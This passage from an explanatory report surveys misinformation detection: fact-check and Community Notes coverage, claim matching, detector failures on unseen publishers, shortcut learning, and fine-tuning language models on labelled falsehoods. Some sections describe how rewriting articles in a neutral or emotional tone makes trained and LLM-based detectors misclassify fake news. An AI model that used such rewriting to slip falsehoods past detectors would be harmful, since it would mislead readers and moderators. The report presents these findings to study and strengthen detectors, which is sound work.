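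Part of the wait may be worthwhile, because verdicts change. Of 43,782 notes that X displayed between November 2022 and July 2024, 30.2% later disappeared, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026). A dataset that copied each note as soon as it appeared would have included the ones that later disappeared. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), half of the posts that lost their helpful note did so within 15.5 hours of getting it. Waiting a day after a note appeared before copying its label would have avoided more than half of these reversals.

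### What the collections contain

Professional fact-checking is shrinking. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than thirty stopped. The count was for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a university centre that has tracked these projects since 2014. It covers projects, not fact-checks, and there seems to be no recent total to compare with the 251,590 fact-checks that Quelle and colleagues gathered. However, Ryan (2025), in *2025 census*, reported that the number of fact-check articles was already falling in the first part of 2025.

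Community Notes is growing. Purnell counted 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. His success rates imply that about 40,600 were displayed, or roughly 5,800 a month. That is slightly below the usual 7,000 fact-checks a month in the collection by Quelle and colleagues. Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes per day was 86% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, and they partly credit AI writers for the increase.

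Raters are in short supply. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) reports that the number of submitted notes grew by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number of ratings hardly changed. Better notes can still produce more labels from the same number of ratings. In Purnell's data, volunteers gave 304 ratings for every AI-written note that X displayed and 908 for every human-written one.

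Both kinds of collection have large gaps. The projects in the Duke count work in 70 languages, a small fraction of the languages people speak. The count does not show how much they publish in each. Of 1,551 pairs of posts and helpful notes that Arora and colleagues retrieved from one week in May 2026, 961 were in English. In a survey of 141 organisations by the International Fact-Checking Network (2026), coverage also fell in every topic category, most steeply for climate science and historical claims.

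In the election study, the type of claim mattered more to whether fact-checkers covered a rumour than how fast it spread, although researchers usually say that fact-checkers favour popular claims. Fact-checkers covered 54% of the 26 rumours that spread fastest in their first day, not much more than the 45% they covered among the rest. But they checked all nine rumours about statistically improbable results and only 6 of 32 about people being prevented from voting. Wack and colleagues attribute this difference to a preference for claims that are easy to disprove. Anyone can check a vote count against public records, while what happened to one voter at a polling station may leave no record.

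Popularity may still matter. The researchers who recorded the 135 rumours left out those that hardly spread, so the study compares popular rumours with very popular ones. The checked rumours also ended up with more posts, a median of 9,613 against 1,687 for the others.

A corpus of fact-checked claims can be misleading because some claims are easier to check than others. Fact-checkers covered 52% of right-leaning rumours and 21% of left-leaning ones, but Wack and colleagues found little evidence of a partisan effect once they accounted for the type of claim and other characteristics. A classifier trained on the checked rumours would not have that information and might learn to treat right-leaning vocabulary as a sign of falsehood.

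Fact-checkers publish few verdicts of "true", so dataset compilers often use articles from a handful of mainstream publishers as their true examples. Verhoeven and colleagues warn that a model can then score well by recognising the publishers' style, without learning anything about accuracy.

Platform funding has become scarcer since early 2025, when Meta ended its US programme that paid fact-checkers to review posts on Facebook and Instagram. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, stopped publishing that year after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. In a survey by the fact-checking network, cited in Ryan's 2026 census, three quarters of organisations described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had cut staff in 2025. The effect on the number of verdicts is hard to estimate. The number of projects fell by only about 4% in the year to June 2026, and some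 of the losses had other causes. The Washington Post, for example, dropped its Fact Checker column after the journalist who wrote it took a buyout.

Growth in Community Notes may not make up for these losses, because the volunteers who write the notes use professional fact-checks. Earlier research cited by Miller and colleagues found that crowdsourced corrections tend to build on them when a topic is common.

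### When an old verdict covers a new post

The first wave of attention to a claim is usually over by the time a model has learnt the verdict, so the verdict is mostly useful when the claim returns. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) points out that people often repeat misleading claims in other channels and translate them into other languages, so one fact-check can answer many posts. Each repetition also lowers the missing mass, the probability that the next claim is not in the corpus.

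A fact-checker's verdict still holds when someone repeats the claim in different words, but it doesn't settle a new case when someone tells the same story with new names and dates. The Russian defence ministry did this when it reused its explanation for the damaged cathedral in Odesa for a case in Kyiv. Wack and colleagues followed this rule by leaving fact-checks about similar incidents in previous elections out of their count.

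Claim matching means finding an existing fact-check that covers a newly encountered claim. A typical system works in four steps.

1. **Encode the claim.** A model turns each new post into a list of numbers called an embedding, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It has already done the same for every checked claim.
2. **Retrieve candidates.** The program compares the lists and picks the checked claims closest to the post. This is cheap, even with many thousands of claims.
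3. **Rerank them.** A slower model reads the post together with each candidate and puts the candidates in a better order.
4. **Apply a threshold.** If the best candidate scores above a set limit, the system uses its verdict. Otherwise it reports that it found no match.

The system needs the threshold because some checked claim will always be the closest to a post, even when none applies. A high threshold makes the system miss real matches, and a low one makes it attach verdicts to the wrong posts.

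*SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) was a competition in which 31 teams matched social media posts with fact-checks, sometimes across languages. Teams most often improved the encoding by fine-tuning the model on correct pairs, and many improved it further with "hard negatives", candidates that look right but do not apply. Translating everything into English worked well, but models given the original text did about as well, so a verdict published in one language can be useful in others where few fact-checkers work.

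To test claim matching across platforms, Arora and colleagues took 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X in the last week of May 2026 and searched for them in 12.8 million posts from a two-week period on Bluesky, a smaller rival. They found 140 of the claims (41%), and 102 (30%) appeared in at least one Bluesky post made after the note was available. Two weeks is too short to catch claims that return after months. The study also excluded claims that depend on a particular picture or video, which made up 398 of the 961 English pairs of posts and notes, so the figures apply only to claims made in text.

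This measures how many checked claims come back. A system's users would want to know what share of the claims they meet have already been checked, but there seems to be no good measurement of that. About 12% of the fact-checks in the collection by Quelle and colleagues matched another, which probably understates that share because fact-checkers avoid repeating each other's work.

The system that Arora and colleagues built follows the same steps, with two additions. A first filter, which takes little compute, discards posts that share too few distinctive words with any note. At the end, a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks whether each of the three closest notes applies. The researchers tested the system on 906 Bluesky posts known to have an applicable note. The stages before the language model lost only 9 of these posts, and the language model rejected the right note for another 262. The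 system matched the remaining 635 posts (70.1%) to the right note. Real performance is probably lower, because the researchers found the 906 posts with similar search tools, so the test left out posts that such tools miss.

Deciding whether a note applies is harder than finding it. On a balanced set of 300 pairs, 96% of the matches that GPT-5.6 Sol accepted were correct, but it accepted only 65% of the applicable notes. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model, accepted 89% of the applicable notes, but only 76% of its matches were correct. When the full system ran on 1.8 million new posts, the share of correct matches fell to 72.6%. This fall is unsurprising because few posts in an ordinary stream have an applicable note, so the system has many more chances to accept a wrong one. People also find this judgment difficult. Two annotators who independently judged a sample of these matches agreed on only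 74% of them before discussing their differences.

Some typical matching errors concern who or what a post is about. One post said that "that guy" was sorry only because he got caught, and the language model attached a note about a particular celebrity's apology because it took the missing name from the note. Other errors concern time. A note correcting a claim that the temperature in a country is 55°C today does not apply to a forecast of 55°C for tomorrow. Notes also go out of date when a policy changes or a court rules, and a false claim about infection rates can become true a week later. The system can also miss a match when a post mentions Google and the note mentions its parent company, Alphabet.

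### Updating a system with new verdicts

Developers can give a system new verdicts by adding them to the list it matches against or by retraining a model on them. Adding to the list is quick, and at the prices Arora and colleagues paid, encoding a text of this kind costs less than a thousandth of a cent. Most of the expense comes from checking posts against the list, which costs about $151 per million posts, nearly all of it for the language model's final decisions. Checking the English-language Bluesky posts in their study would cost roughly $140 a day, excluding hosting. The remaining delay is the time it takes to reach the verdict. The system can then label earlier posts. Of the matching Bluesky posts that appeared before the note was ready, two thirds could have received it within a day.

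Retraining adds a wait for the next update. Suppose that verdicts take four days, that attention to a claim halves every 43 hours as in the election study, and that verdicts arrive evenly between updates T hours apart. The average share of exposure still to come when the updated model goes into service is then

2^(−d/h) × h/(T ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h)).

The results below are illustrative and also assume that training and testing take no time.

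| Time between updates | Average share of exposure still to come |
|---|---|
| None (immediate) | 21% |
| One day | 18% |
| One week | 7% |
| 30 days | 1.8% |
| One year | 0.15% |

Retraining monthly instead of yearly therefore helps very little with claims that are still in their first wave. Weekly or daily retraining would help more, but developers would have to test the model every time, because training on new falsehoods could also make it more likely to reject true claims. There seem to be no published costs for running a misinformation detector on such a schedule.

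A matching system is also easier to correct. If volunteers change their minds about a note, an operator can delete it from the list and the system will stop using it immediately. A model trained on the note needs further training to undo the effect, and may have applied what it learnt to other claims in the meantime. But a retrained model might also reject related claims that nobody has checked, whereas matching only catches posts that make the same claim. Whether that is worth the extra delay depends on how well such models generalise. Neither kind of update shortens the wait for a verdict, during which the claim spreads fastest and a system has to judge it without a label.

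## How trained detectors perform on unseen years, topics and publishers

Before anyone has checked a claim, a trained detector can judge it only by what it learnt from older examples. How well this works depends on what has changed since then. Verhoeven and colleagues trained detectors on news articles from 2017 to 2022. A new subject, COVID-19, did not lower the detectors' scores, but an unfamiliar kind of publisher could cut them by half or more. The features that detectors learn explain this difference.

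### What a classifier can pick up from text

A classifier can learn to distrust the word "Patriot", emotional wording, capital letters, a subject or a politician's name. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) cites research that traced detectors' errors to links between names and labels that held in past news but not in later news. Publishers also leave traces in their articles, such as standard bylines and requests for donations.

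Raza and colleagues list six linguistic patterns that they believe recur in false claims about health, politics and science. The examples below are invented and are all about the fire at the Kyiv monastery.

| Pattern | What the writer does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged assertion | Makes a claim without committing to it | "Some experts believe a Patriot hit the cathedral." |
| False presupposition | Builds a false premise into a question or statement | "When will Kyiv admit that it burned its own cathedral?" |
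| Citation fabrication | Cites a source that does not exist | "According to a NATO study, the missile had expired." |
| Emotive amplification | Replaces evidence with emotion | "The SHOCKING truth about the cathedral fire!" |
| False balance | Presents a fringe view as equally credible | "Most investigators blame a drone, but others say it was a missile." |
| Temporal manipulation | Suggests a cause through timing | "Days after new Patriots arrived, the cathedral burned." |

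A detector can spot a hedge or a word in capitals from the text alone. But a fabricated citation looks just like a real one, a presupposition is false only if it contradicts the facts, and balance is false only if the evidence favours one side. Recognising half of the list therefore requires knowledge of the world as well as of language.

The patterns visible in the text also occur in accurate reporting. Careful journalists hedge when they cannot verify something, and reputable newspapers publish angry opinion pieces. Verhoeven and colleagues had a language model rate how subjective the articles in their collection were, and it rated about 73% "mixed" or above. Emotional and subjective writing was more closely associated with a publisher's political leaning than with its reliability. Emotion is a weak sign of unreliability in a collection this varied, but it can be a strong one in a small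 collection, and a detector trained on such a collection will learn to depend on it.

### One changed number

The sentence "In November 2022, a missile killed two workers at a grain-drying facility in Przewodów" is true. Changing "two" to "twelve" makes it false but leaves its style the same. Linguists call two sentences that differ in a single element a minimal pair. A detector that relies only on style must give both sentences the same score, so it accepts both or rejects both and gets exactly one right. Its accuracy on a test made up of minimal pairs is therefore 50%, and more training on style won't improve it.

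A true claim can also come in a manipulative style. "The SHOCKING truth they buried: a UKRAINIAN missile killed two Poles!" uses capitals and suggests a cover-up, but its claim about the missile matches what Polish prosecutors concluded. A detector that has learnt to distrust this style would wrongly flag it as misinformation.

Minimal pairs prove that style does not determine truth, but style can still help a detector. If reporters and people who write false claims differ in style, a detector can use that difference for as long as it lasts, just as it could use the imaginary hoaxer's preference for 1 January.

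Lu and Setiawan tested how well a language model judges claims when the names are hidden but the rest of the wording is kept. They asked Qwen3-14B, which had no special training for the task, whether each of 2,554 fact-checked claims from a collection called AVeriTeC was true. The model was right 71.0% of the time with the names in place and 67.8% of the time with placeholders instead. Calling every claim false would have been right 67.9% of the time.

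The small change in accuracy greatly understates the loss, because about two thirds of the claims are false. The share of true claims that the model accepted fell from 42% to 13%. If true and false claims counted equally, its accuracy would have fallen from 63% to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. In one case, the model rated the claim that Russia had developed a new COVID-19 vaccine as certainly true, but rated it as certainly false when the country and disease were hidden. This model could detect very little from wording alone, although a detector trained on the collection might have done better.

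### Shortcut learning

In shortcut learning, a detector relies on features that correlate with the labels in its training data but have no bearing on whether a text is true. This is hard to notice in an ordinary test because the same features still correlate with the same labels. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) exposed it by reversing this correlation. For example, they selected training texts so that the false ones were mostly negative in tone and the true ones mostly positive, then tested the detector on texts with the opposite pairing. For comparison, they trained the same detector on a random sample of equal size.

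One detector in the study used DeBERTa, a language model built to represent text as numbers for tasks such as classification. Reversing the link with tone cut its accuracy on PHEME, a collection of rumours from Twitter, from 89.7% to 31.0%. Random guessing would be right about half the time on a balanced test, so a score this low suggests that the detector had learnt to rely on tone, which now led to wrong answers. The effect varied a great deal among the study's 16 collections. On political articles from the PolitiFact collection, the same reversal lowered accuracy by only five percentage points, and on a few collections some reversals raised it.

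Wan and colleagues also planted their own cues by using a language model to change the emotion, tone or word choice of the texts. Trained detectors that averaged 77% to 80% accuracy in ordinary tests fell to between 6% and 19% when the test reversed a planted cue. These figures show how readily detectors learn a cue, but they don't estimate performance in use. Accuracy changed only slightly when the researchers tested detectors on altered texts without reversing a cue. Training with a planted emotional cue also made the detector up to 26.7% better at telling positive texts from negative ones, although that wasn't the task it was being taught.

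The researchers try to weaken the cue by rewriting every text before training and before use. The largest relative gain in accuracy was 838%, from 6.8% to 63.9%. When the emotional cue was reversed, detectors using the best version of this method were between 40% and 51% accurate, still about as good as guessing.

### The misinfo-general benchmark

Deliberate reversals can show that a weakness exists, but detectors in use face changes that nobody designed. Verhoeven and colleagues built their benchmark, misinfo-general, to imitate such changes. It contains 4.2 million English-language articles from 488 publishers. Fact-checking that many articles by hand would cost too much, so they gave each article its publisher's rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site where volunteers assess news outlets. An article counts as unreliable if its publisher is rated as a questionable source, a conspiracy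 or pseudoscience site, or satire. All other articles count as reliable.

With labels like these, a detector could succeed by recognizing the publisher's name. The researchers therefore masked web links and publishers' references to themselves, and removed duplicates and badly garbled texts. Removing these texts and news aggregators cut the original collection by 43%.

The baseline detector uses DeBERTa-v3, a later version of the model in the shortcut tests. Verhoeven and colleagues kept most of its weights fixed and trained mainly the final layers, which turn its representation of an article into a verdict. The detector reads only the first 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. They trained it separately for each test and held back a different part of the collection every time:

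- **Time.** The detector trains on one year and faces articles from other years by the same publishers.
- **Event.** It trains on articles without any COVID-19 keywords and faces articles that contain them.
- **Topic.** An algorithm sorts each year's articles into ten topics, and the smallest topics are for testing only. In 2020 these were local politics, crime, armed conflict and the Biden administration.
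- **Publisher.** The test articles come from the least prolific publishers, none of which appear in training.
- **Political leaning.** The detector trains without either the left-leaning or the right-leaning publishers and then faces the missing group.
- **Type of misinformation.** It trains without either the questionable sources or the conspiracy and pseudoscience sites.

The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient for each test, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a test had equal numbers of reliable and unreliable articles, and the detector misclassified both kinds equally often, a coefficient of 0.46 would mean 73% correct and 0.19 would mean about 60%.

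| Held out of training | Familiar data | Unseen data |
|---|---|---|
| Random articles (for comparison) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Least prolific publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Questionable sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |

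Even on articles like those it was trained on, the detector's scores are modest, mainly because it misses many unreliable articles. Studies have reported high accuracy for similar detectors on other collections, which suggests that those collections are easier to classify than news in general.

### Why a new event did no harm and a new kind of source did

Pandemic news contained words that were rare or absent in the detector's training data. The news in DeBERTa-v3's original training data ended in February 2019, so it included no pandemic coverage. The detector's score still held up. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that established publishers wrote about COVID-19 much as they had written about everything else. A detector that relies on a publisher's writing style could therefore still work when the topic is new.

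The test was easier than a real outbreak for two reasons. The researchers pooled all six years, so the training set included articles on other subjects from the pandemic years. Their keywords also included common words such as "mask" and "lockdown", which brought in articles that had little to do with the virus.

A detector cannot rely on familiar style when it is tested on a new kind of publisher. When the training data lacked questionable sources, the detector had learnt about unreliability mainly from conspiracy and pseudoscience sites, which are easier to recognise because they often cover distinctive subjects. It therefore had little basis for flagging questionable sources, which Verhoeven and colleagues describe as trying to imitate reliable news. In the opposite test, a detector was trained on questionable sources but no conspiracy sites, and its performance barely dropped when it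 was tested on conspiracy sites.

Political leaning had the largest effect. A detector trained on left-leaning and centrist publishers could barely tell reliable right-leaning publishers from unreliable ones, and leaving left-leaning publishers out of training also reduced performance considerably. Some of the bias remained when the training data covered the whole political spectrum. The researchers estimated that the detector would correctly classify about 93% of articles from a typical reliable centrist publisher and 79% from a reliable right-leaning one, so the right-leaning publisher would face false alarms about three times as often. The detector also recognised only 31% of articles from questionable right-leaning sources, against 46% from questionable left-leaning ones, although the training data contained far more articles from the right-leaning sources.

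Time had a milder effect in misinfo-general than earlier research suggested. According to Verhoeven and colleagues, Horne, Nørregaard and Adali found in 2020 that performance declines quickly on future events, and Bozarth and Budak confirmed this the same year and also found losses in new subject areas. In 2023, Kochkina and colleagues found that scores within one collection greatly overstate performance on other collections or periods. In misinfo-general, a detector trained on articles from 2020 scored 0.47 on articles from both 2020 and 2021, and 0.45 on those from 2022. It scored only 0.34 on articles from 2017, but the publishers in that year's data were also very different. Keeping the publishers the same removes much of what changes when a detector moves to a new collection.

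Detectors still lose much of their accuracy when they are tested on a different collection of articles. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026) tested SheepDog, a detector designed to resist changes of style. After training on older PolitiFact articles, SheepDog correctly classified 90% of the newest ones, but only 67% of articles in a different collection of political news, which included satire and hoaxes. The PolitiFact test had only 90 articles, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

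### More publishers help more than more articles

If detectors learn publishers' habits, one trained on few publishers should fail on others. Verhoeven and colleagues tested this by repeating the publisher experiment with only the most prolific publisher in each rating class, which still left hundreds of thousands of training articles. The coefficient had been about 0.1 lower on unseen publishers than on familiar ones when training included the full range of publishers. With one publisher per class, this gap grew to about 0.5 on average, and it narrowed again with two or three.

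This result casts doubt on detectors trained on collections that take their true examples from a handful of mainstream outlets, as many do. Developers will not notice the problem if their test articles come from the same outlets, and adding thousands more articles from those outlets will make it even harder to notice.

Detectors are less accurate on articles from small publishers, even when those publishers appear in the training data. In the researchers' statistical model, having ten times as many training articles from a publisher multiplied the odds of a correct verdict on its articles by 1.91, which would raise a success rate of 50% to 66%. A few prolific publishers supply most of the collection, so average scores mainly reflect performance on their articles. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that their table probably understates how much worse detectors perform on unseen material.

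### What publisher labels can tell us about false claims

The labels in misinfo-general rate publishers, so a detector can score well without detecting false claims. Every article gets its publisher's label, even an accurate football report on a conspiracy site or a false report in a reputable newspaper. The researchers read 157 articles from all classes of publisher and asked whether each article, taken by itself, broke common journalistic norms. They judged 30 (19%) to be probably or almost certainly not credible. Of these, 26 came from publishers classed as questionable or as conspiracy and pseudoscience, so the labels are a rough guide to an article's credibility. But an article can break journalistic norms without making a false claim.

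Verhoeven and colleagues train detectors on publisher ratings, assuming that whatever weakens these detectors would also weaken ones trained on verdicts about articles. This is plausible for changes in style but less certain for a new event, when a publisher's habits may stay the same while its claims are new. The COVID-19 result is therefore weak evidence that detectors can identify new false claims. A detector could have kept its score through the pandemic by recognising unreliable publishers, even if it could not identify which of their statements about the virus were false.

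The detector did more than recognise individual publishers. When the researchers trained the same design to name an article's publisher, it reached a coefficient of only 0.18 and did well only on the most prolific publishers. They also trained the detector fifteen times, leaving out different publishers each time. Its confidence in the right label hardly changed for most publishers, which suggests that it had learnt enough from similar ones. The largest changes mostly affected big, reliable outlets, including the BBC and CBS News.

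One difficult case was a site whose neutrally written articles promote climate change denial, according to Media Bias/Fact Check. As with the minimal pairs, a reader can't tell from the style that something is wrong and has to know something about the climate to see it.

Some larger language models did better than the trained detector, possibly because they had such knowledge. On a sample of about 28,000 articles, the trained detector scored 0.41, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 0.46 and a reasoning model from DeepSeek 0.52. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps often mentioned the reliability of the publishers and people that an article quoted. Verhoeven and colleagues warn that the models may already have known about the articles and events, in which case the comparison overstates how well they generalise. Size alone does not explain the result, since Llama-3-8B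 is much larger than the trained detector but scored only 0.25 on the full collection.

### Testing on single claims

A single claim contains fewer clues to its author's habits than a whole article, and its label refers to the claim itself. Tests on claims therefore better measure whether detectors can reject new falsehoods. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The method computes a direction in these activations that separates false claims from true ones in one labelled collection, then uses that direction to judge claims from another collection.

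Detectors trained on either LIAR or FACTORS and tested on the other collection lost 5–10% of their original accuracy. Some models trained on AVeriTeC and tested on FACTORS lost up to 20%. The paper attributes the difference partly to the balance of labels and partly to AVeriTeC's dependence on retrieved documents, without which many of its claims are hard to judge. If this is right, a good training collection contains similar numbers of true and false claims that make sense by themselves.

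These losses are relative, so a detector that starts at 60% accuracy and loses a tenth of it ends at 54%, not far above chance. The method also depends on what the language model learnt before it saw any labelled claims, so good transfer may come more from the model's general knowledge than from the labels.

There is less evidence about claims that appear after training. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) held out 3,578 recent claims by date but tested language models without training any of them on the older claims, so its results don't show how much training on labelled examples helps.

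### When language models rewrite the text

A language model can change an article's tone in seconds, whether the user wants to evade a detector or simply to improve the writing. Features that a detector learnt to associate with real or fake articles written by people may then no longer indicate the same labels. Tahmasebi and colleagues measured this effect with the F1 score, which combines the share of a detector's "fake" verdicts that are correct with the share of fakes that it finds. They averaged it with the corresponding score for real articles, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

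When articles were rewritten in a different tone, a trained detector's score fell from 81 to 60 on political news from PolitiFact and from 74 to 58 on celebrity news from the GossipCop collection. Two language models without special training lost only 4 to 5 points, but they had started lower, between 47 and 73. Some of the loss may reflect altered facts. An expert who compared 30 rewritten articles with their originals found changed facts in three of the ten negative versions, but none in the ten neutral ones.

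The verdicts of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the untrained models, varied with the tone of the stories. In a test of 792 real and 792 fake celebrity stories, it called 27% of all the stories fake in their original form, 23% in a neutral version, 59% in a negative version and 53% in a positive version. The stories were largely the same each time, so the difference came mainly from the model's response bias. It was poor at telling real from fake in every version. With negative versions, for example, it caught 64% of the fake stories but also rejected 54% of the real ones.

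Neutral writing did the most damage in this study, because it helped fake articles pass as real. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) found nearly the opposite in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*. When they tested three small language models without special training, sensational or emotional versions did nearly all the damage. The studies used different instructions and software to rewrite the articles, and the models' initial biases may also matter. Llama-3.1-8B already accepted two thirds of the fake celebrity stories as real, so a neutral tone made that tendency worse. A model inclined to call articles fake would suffer more from a sensational tone. Singh and colleagues do not report errors on real and fake articles separately, so their results cannot show whether initial bias explains the difference.

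In the most demanding tests by Singh and colleagues, rewriting the articles reduced the models' accuracy to between 56% and 69% of its original level. On one collection, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 87% to about 49%. The models stayed about as confident as before, so their confidence would be a poor guide to which cases need human review. The same software produced all the rewritten articles, and the researchers could not rule out that such texts would confuse these models on any task. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may cope better. Trained detectors are also vulnerable. Singh and colleagues cite earlier research in which imitating a credible outlet's style reduced these detectors' F1 score by up to about 38%.

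Tahmasebi and colleagues propose rewriting every article in a neutral tone, both before training a detector and before using it. On neutral versions of the PolitiFact articles, their detector reached an accuracy of 88%, compared with 83% for SheepDog. On celebrity news, the figures were 79% and 52%. The method prevents a detector from relying on emotion, but it leaves an article's factual claims unchanged. A false claim that the missile in Przewodów killed twelve people would remain in the neutral version, and the detector would need the true number to reject it.

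## Training language models on labelled falsehoods

A language model may have learnt how many people died in Przewodów before it is trained to judge claims, but it can still agree with a user who wrongly says twelve. To correct this, Raza and colleagues propose fine-tuning models on false claims paired with corrections. They report that small models trained this way reject many more false claims that were not in the training data. In May 2026, however, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues reported in *Negation Neglect* that language models fine-tuned on documents marked as false learnt to treat the documents' claims as true. Both findings could be right, because the two groups presented falsehoods in different formats and tested for different things.

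### From psychology to fine-tuning

Raza and colleagues call their method "model immunization", after a theory of persuasion from the early 1960s. The psychologist William McGuire argued that people can build resistance to misleading messages, much as vaccination helps them resist a virus. According to *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026), an inoculation message combines a warning that someone is about to try to persuade you with arguments or tools for resisting. For example, it might warn newspaper readers that an army that has hit a church may blame the defender's missiles, and explain how investigators tell drone wreckage from missile wreckage.

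Sander van der Linden, a psychologist who studies inoculation, and Yara Kyrychenko published a parallel proposal, *Large language models need immunisation to protect against misinformation*, in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) classify both this proposal and the method of Raza and colleagues as immunisation during training, as opposed to warnings in a model's prompt.

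The analogy with people is loose. Psychologists expose people to a weakened form of the misleading argument, while Raza and colleagues give the model the whole claim. More importantly, a person who reads "the following is false" knows not to believe the claim that comes next. During fine-tuning, the warning may be just more text for the model to predict, and only an experiment can show whether the model learns to treat the claim as false.

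### How the method works

Developers collect claims that fact-checkers have found false. They may add machine-written falsehoods to cover types that the collection lacks. Reviewers then pair each claim with a correction. For example, the input might be "A Ukrainian missile wrecked the cathedral in Odesa" and the desired output "This is false. A Russian strike damaged the cathedral."

Developers then choose a dose, the share of the fine-tuning text made up of these pairs. Raza and colleagues expect a very small dose to have no effect and worry that a very large one could teach the model to produce misinformation. They recommend 5–10%, spread throughout training. They also want the claims to vary in subject, language and wording, so that the model does not just memorise them.

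Every falsehood must carry an explicit label, they write, because without one "immunization becomes poison". They would also store the falsehoods separately from factual data and record where each one came from, so that no system can retrieve one as a fact. This separation ends when training begins, because both kinds of example adjust the same weights. From then on, the only protection is what the model learns from the labels.

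What a model learns from a labelled falsehood depends partly on which words the program counts towards the training penalty. If it counts only the correction, training makes the correction more probable when a user states the claim, without directly training the model to write the claim. Counting the claim as well trains the model to write both the falsehood and the correction. Raza and colleagues say that their training penalises a model for reproducing a false claim, but ordinary fine-tuning has no separate penalty of that kind, because it only raises the probability of the target text. They do not make clear which words they counted.

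To save computing power, Raza and colleagues used a form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the fine-tuned model uses W + BA instead, where B and A are much smaller tables. A table with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million weights. At the size they chose, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. Training one model took about two hours on a single graphics processor.

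### What the experiments found

The training data combined 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science with 30,609 question-and-answer pairs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The claims came from LIAR, a collection of verdicts by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and from the fact-checkers Health Feedback, Snopes and AFP. The false claims made up 5% of the examples, but the recommended dose refers to their share of the text, which may differ from 5% because the examples vary in length.

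Raza and colleagues trained four models with between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, and tested them on 200 false claims held out of training. The models' average rejection rate rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. The rate rose from 41.5% to 68.0% for Phi-3-mini, the smallest model, and from 51.0% to 82.5% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy also rose from 40.1% to 52.5% on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead models to repeat popular misconceptions.

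With 200 claims, the margin of error on a rejection rate is about six or seven percentage points, so luck in the choice of claims cannot explain a rise of thirty points. But there is only one result for each model, and there is no indication of how much it would vary if the training were repeated.

They also varied the dose for one model, Mistral-7B. The last column shows its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects, which they used to check for damage to the model's other abilities.

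| Dose | Rejection rate | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 42.3% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 64.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 79.0% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 56.8% | 55.2% |

The 2% dose produced more than half of the rise in rejections seen at 5%. Beyond 10%, the model gained little and lost more general knowledge. Raza and colleagues report a loss of 1.9 points at the 20% dose, but they measure it from the 10% dose. Compared with the untrained model, the loss is 3.2 points.

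The rows may differ in more than the share of false claims. To reach 20% with all 30,609 truthful pairs, the researchers would have needed about 7,650 false claims, nearly five times as many as they used at 5%. They must have found more claims, repeated some or left out truthful pairs, and any of these could affect the result. The size of the corpus is also uncertain, because the main text gives 1,611 claims and the appendix gives 1,847. The 200 test claims could account for all but 36 of the difference.

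In a third experiment, Raza and colleagues trained a model only on health claims. It rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 61.8% of political ones and 68.5% of scientific ones. They interpret this as partial transfer to new subjects, which suggests that the model learnt patterns and not just particular claims. But elsewhere in the paper they write that a corpus of health misinformation alone will not protect a model against political falsehoods.

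The experiment cannot show how much the training helped, because the paper does not report what share of claims in each subject the model rejected beforehand. Training on health claims added less than two percentage points if the model already rejected 60% of the political claims, but nearly 22 if it rejected only 40%.

### Other explanations for the higher rejection rate

Every claim that the models learnt to judge in training was false. The other examples were reading questions, which don't involve judging a claim. The higher rejection rate could therefore be response bias, with the models answering "This is false" to anything that looks like a claim. Including true claims in the training data would discourage this. Kanaan and colleagues did something similar, training their models on 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones. Raza and colleagues recognise that too much training on health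 misinformation might make a model refuse to discuss vaccines at all, but they report no false-alarm rate.

The improvement on TruthfulQA is some evidence that the models learnt more than a general tendency to reject claims, since the benchmark's questions ask for information instead of presenting a claim to reject. However, the benchmark covers well-known misconceptions, which fact-checkers also write about, so some of its questions may closely resemble claims in the training data.

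Memorized verdicts could also explain much of the improvement. PolitiFact and Snopes publish their verdicts online, where developers collect text to train language models. LIAR dates from 2017, years before any of the four models existed. A model may therefore have stored a verdict during its original training but failed to use it when a user stated the claim. Training the model to correct other claims could make it more likely to use that verdict. That would be useful, but it would not help with claims first made after the original training.

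Testing the models on claims that first appeared after their knowledge cutoff would rule out the possibility that they had memorised the verdicts. Raza and colleagues recommend tests on newly emerging claims as standard practice, but they did not run one. How they separated the 200 test claims from the training claims also matters, because a random split would have made the test easier.

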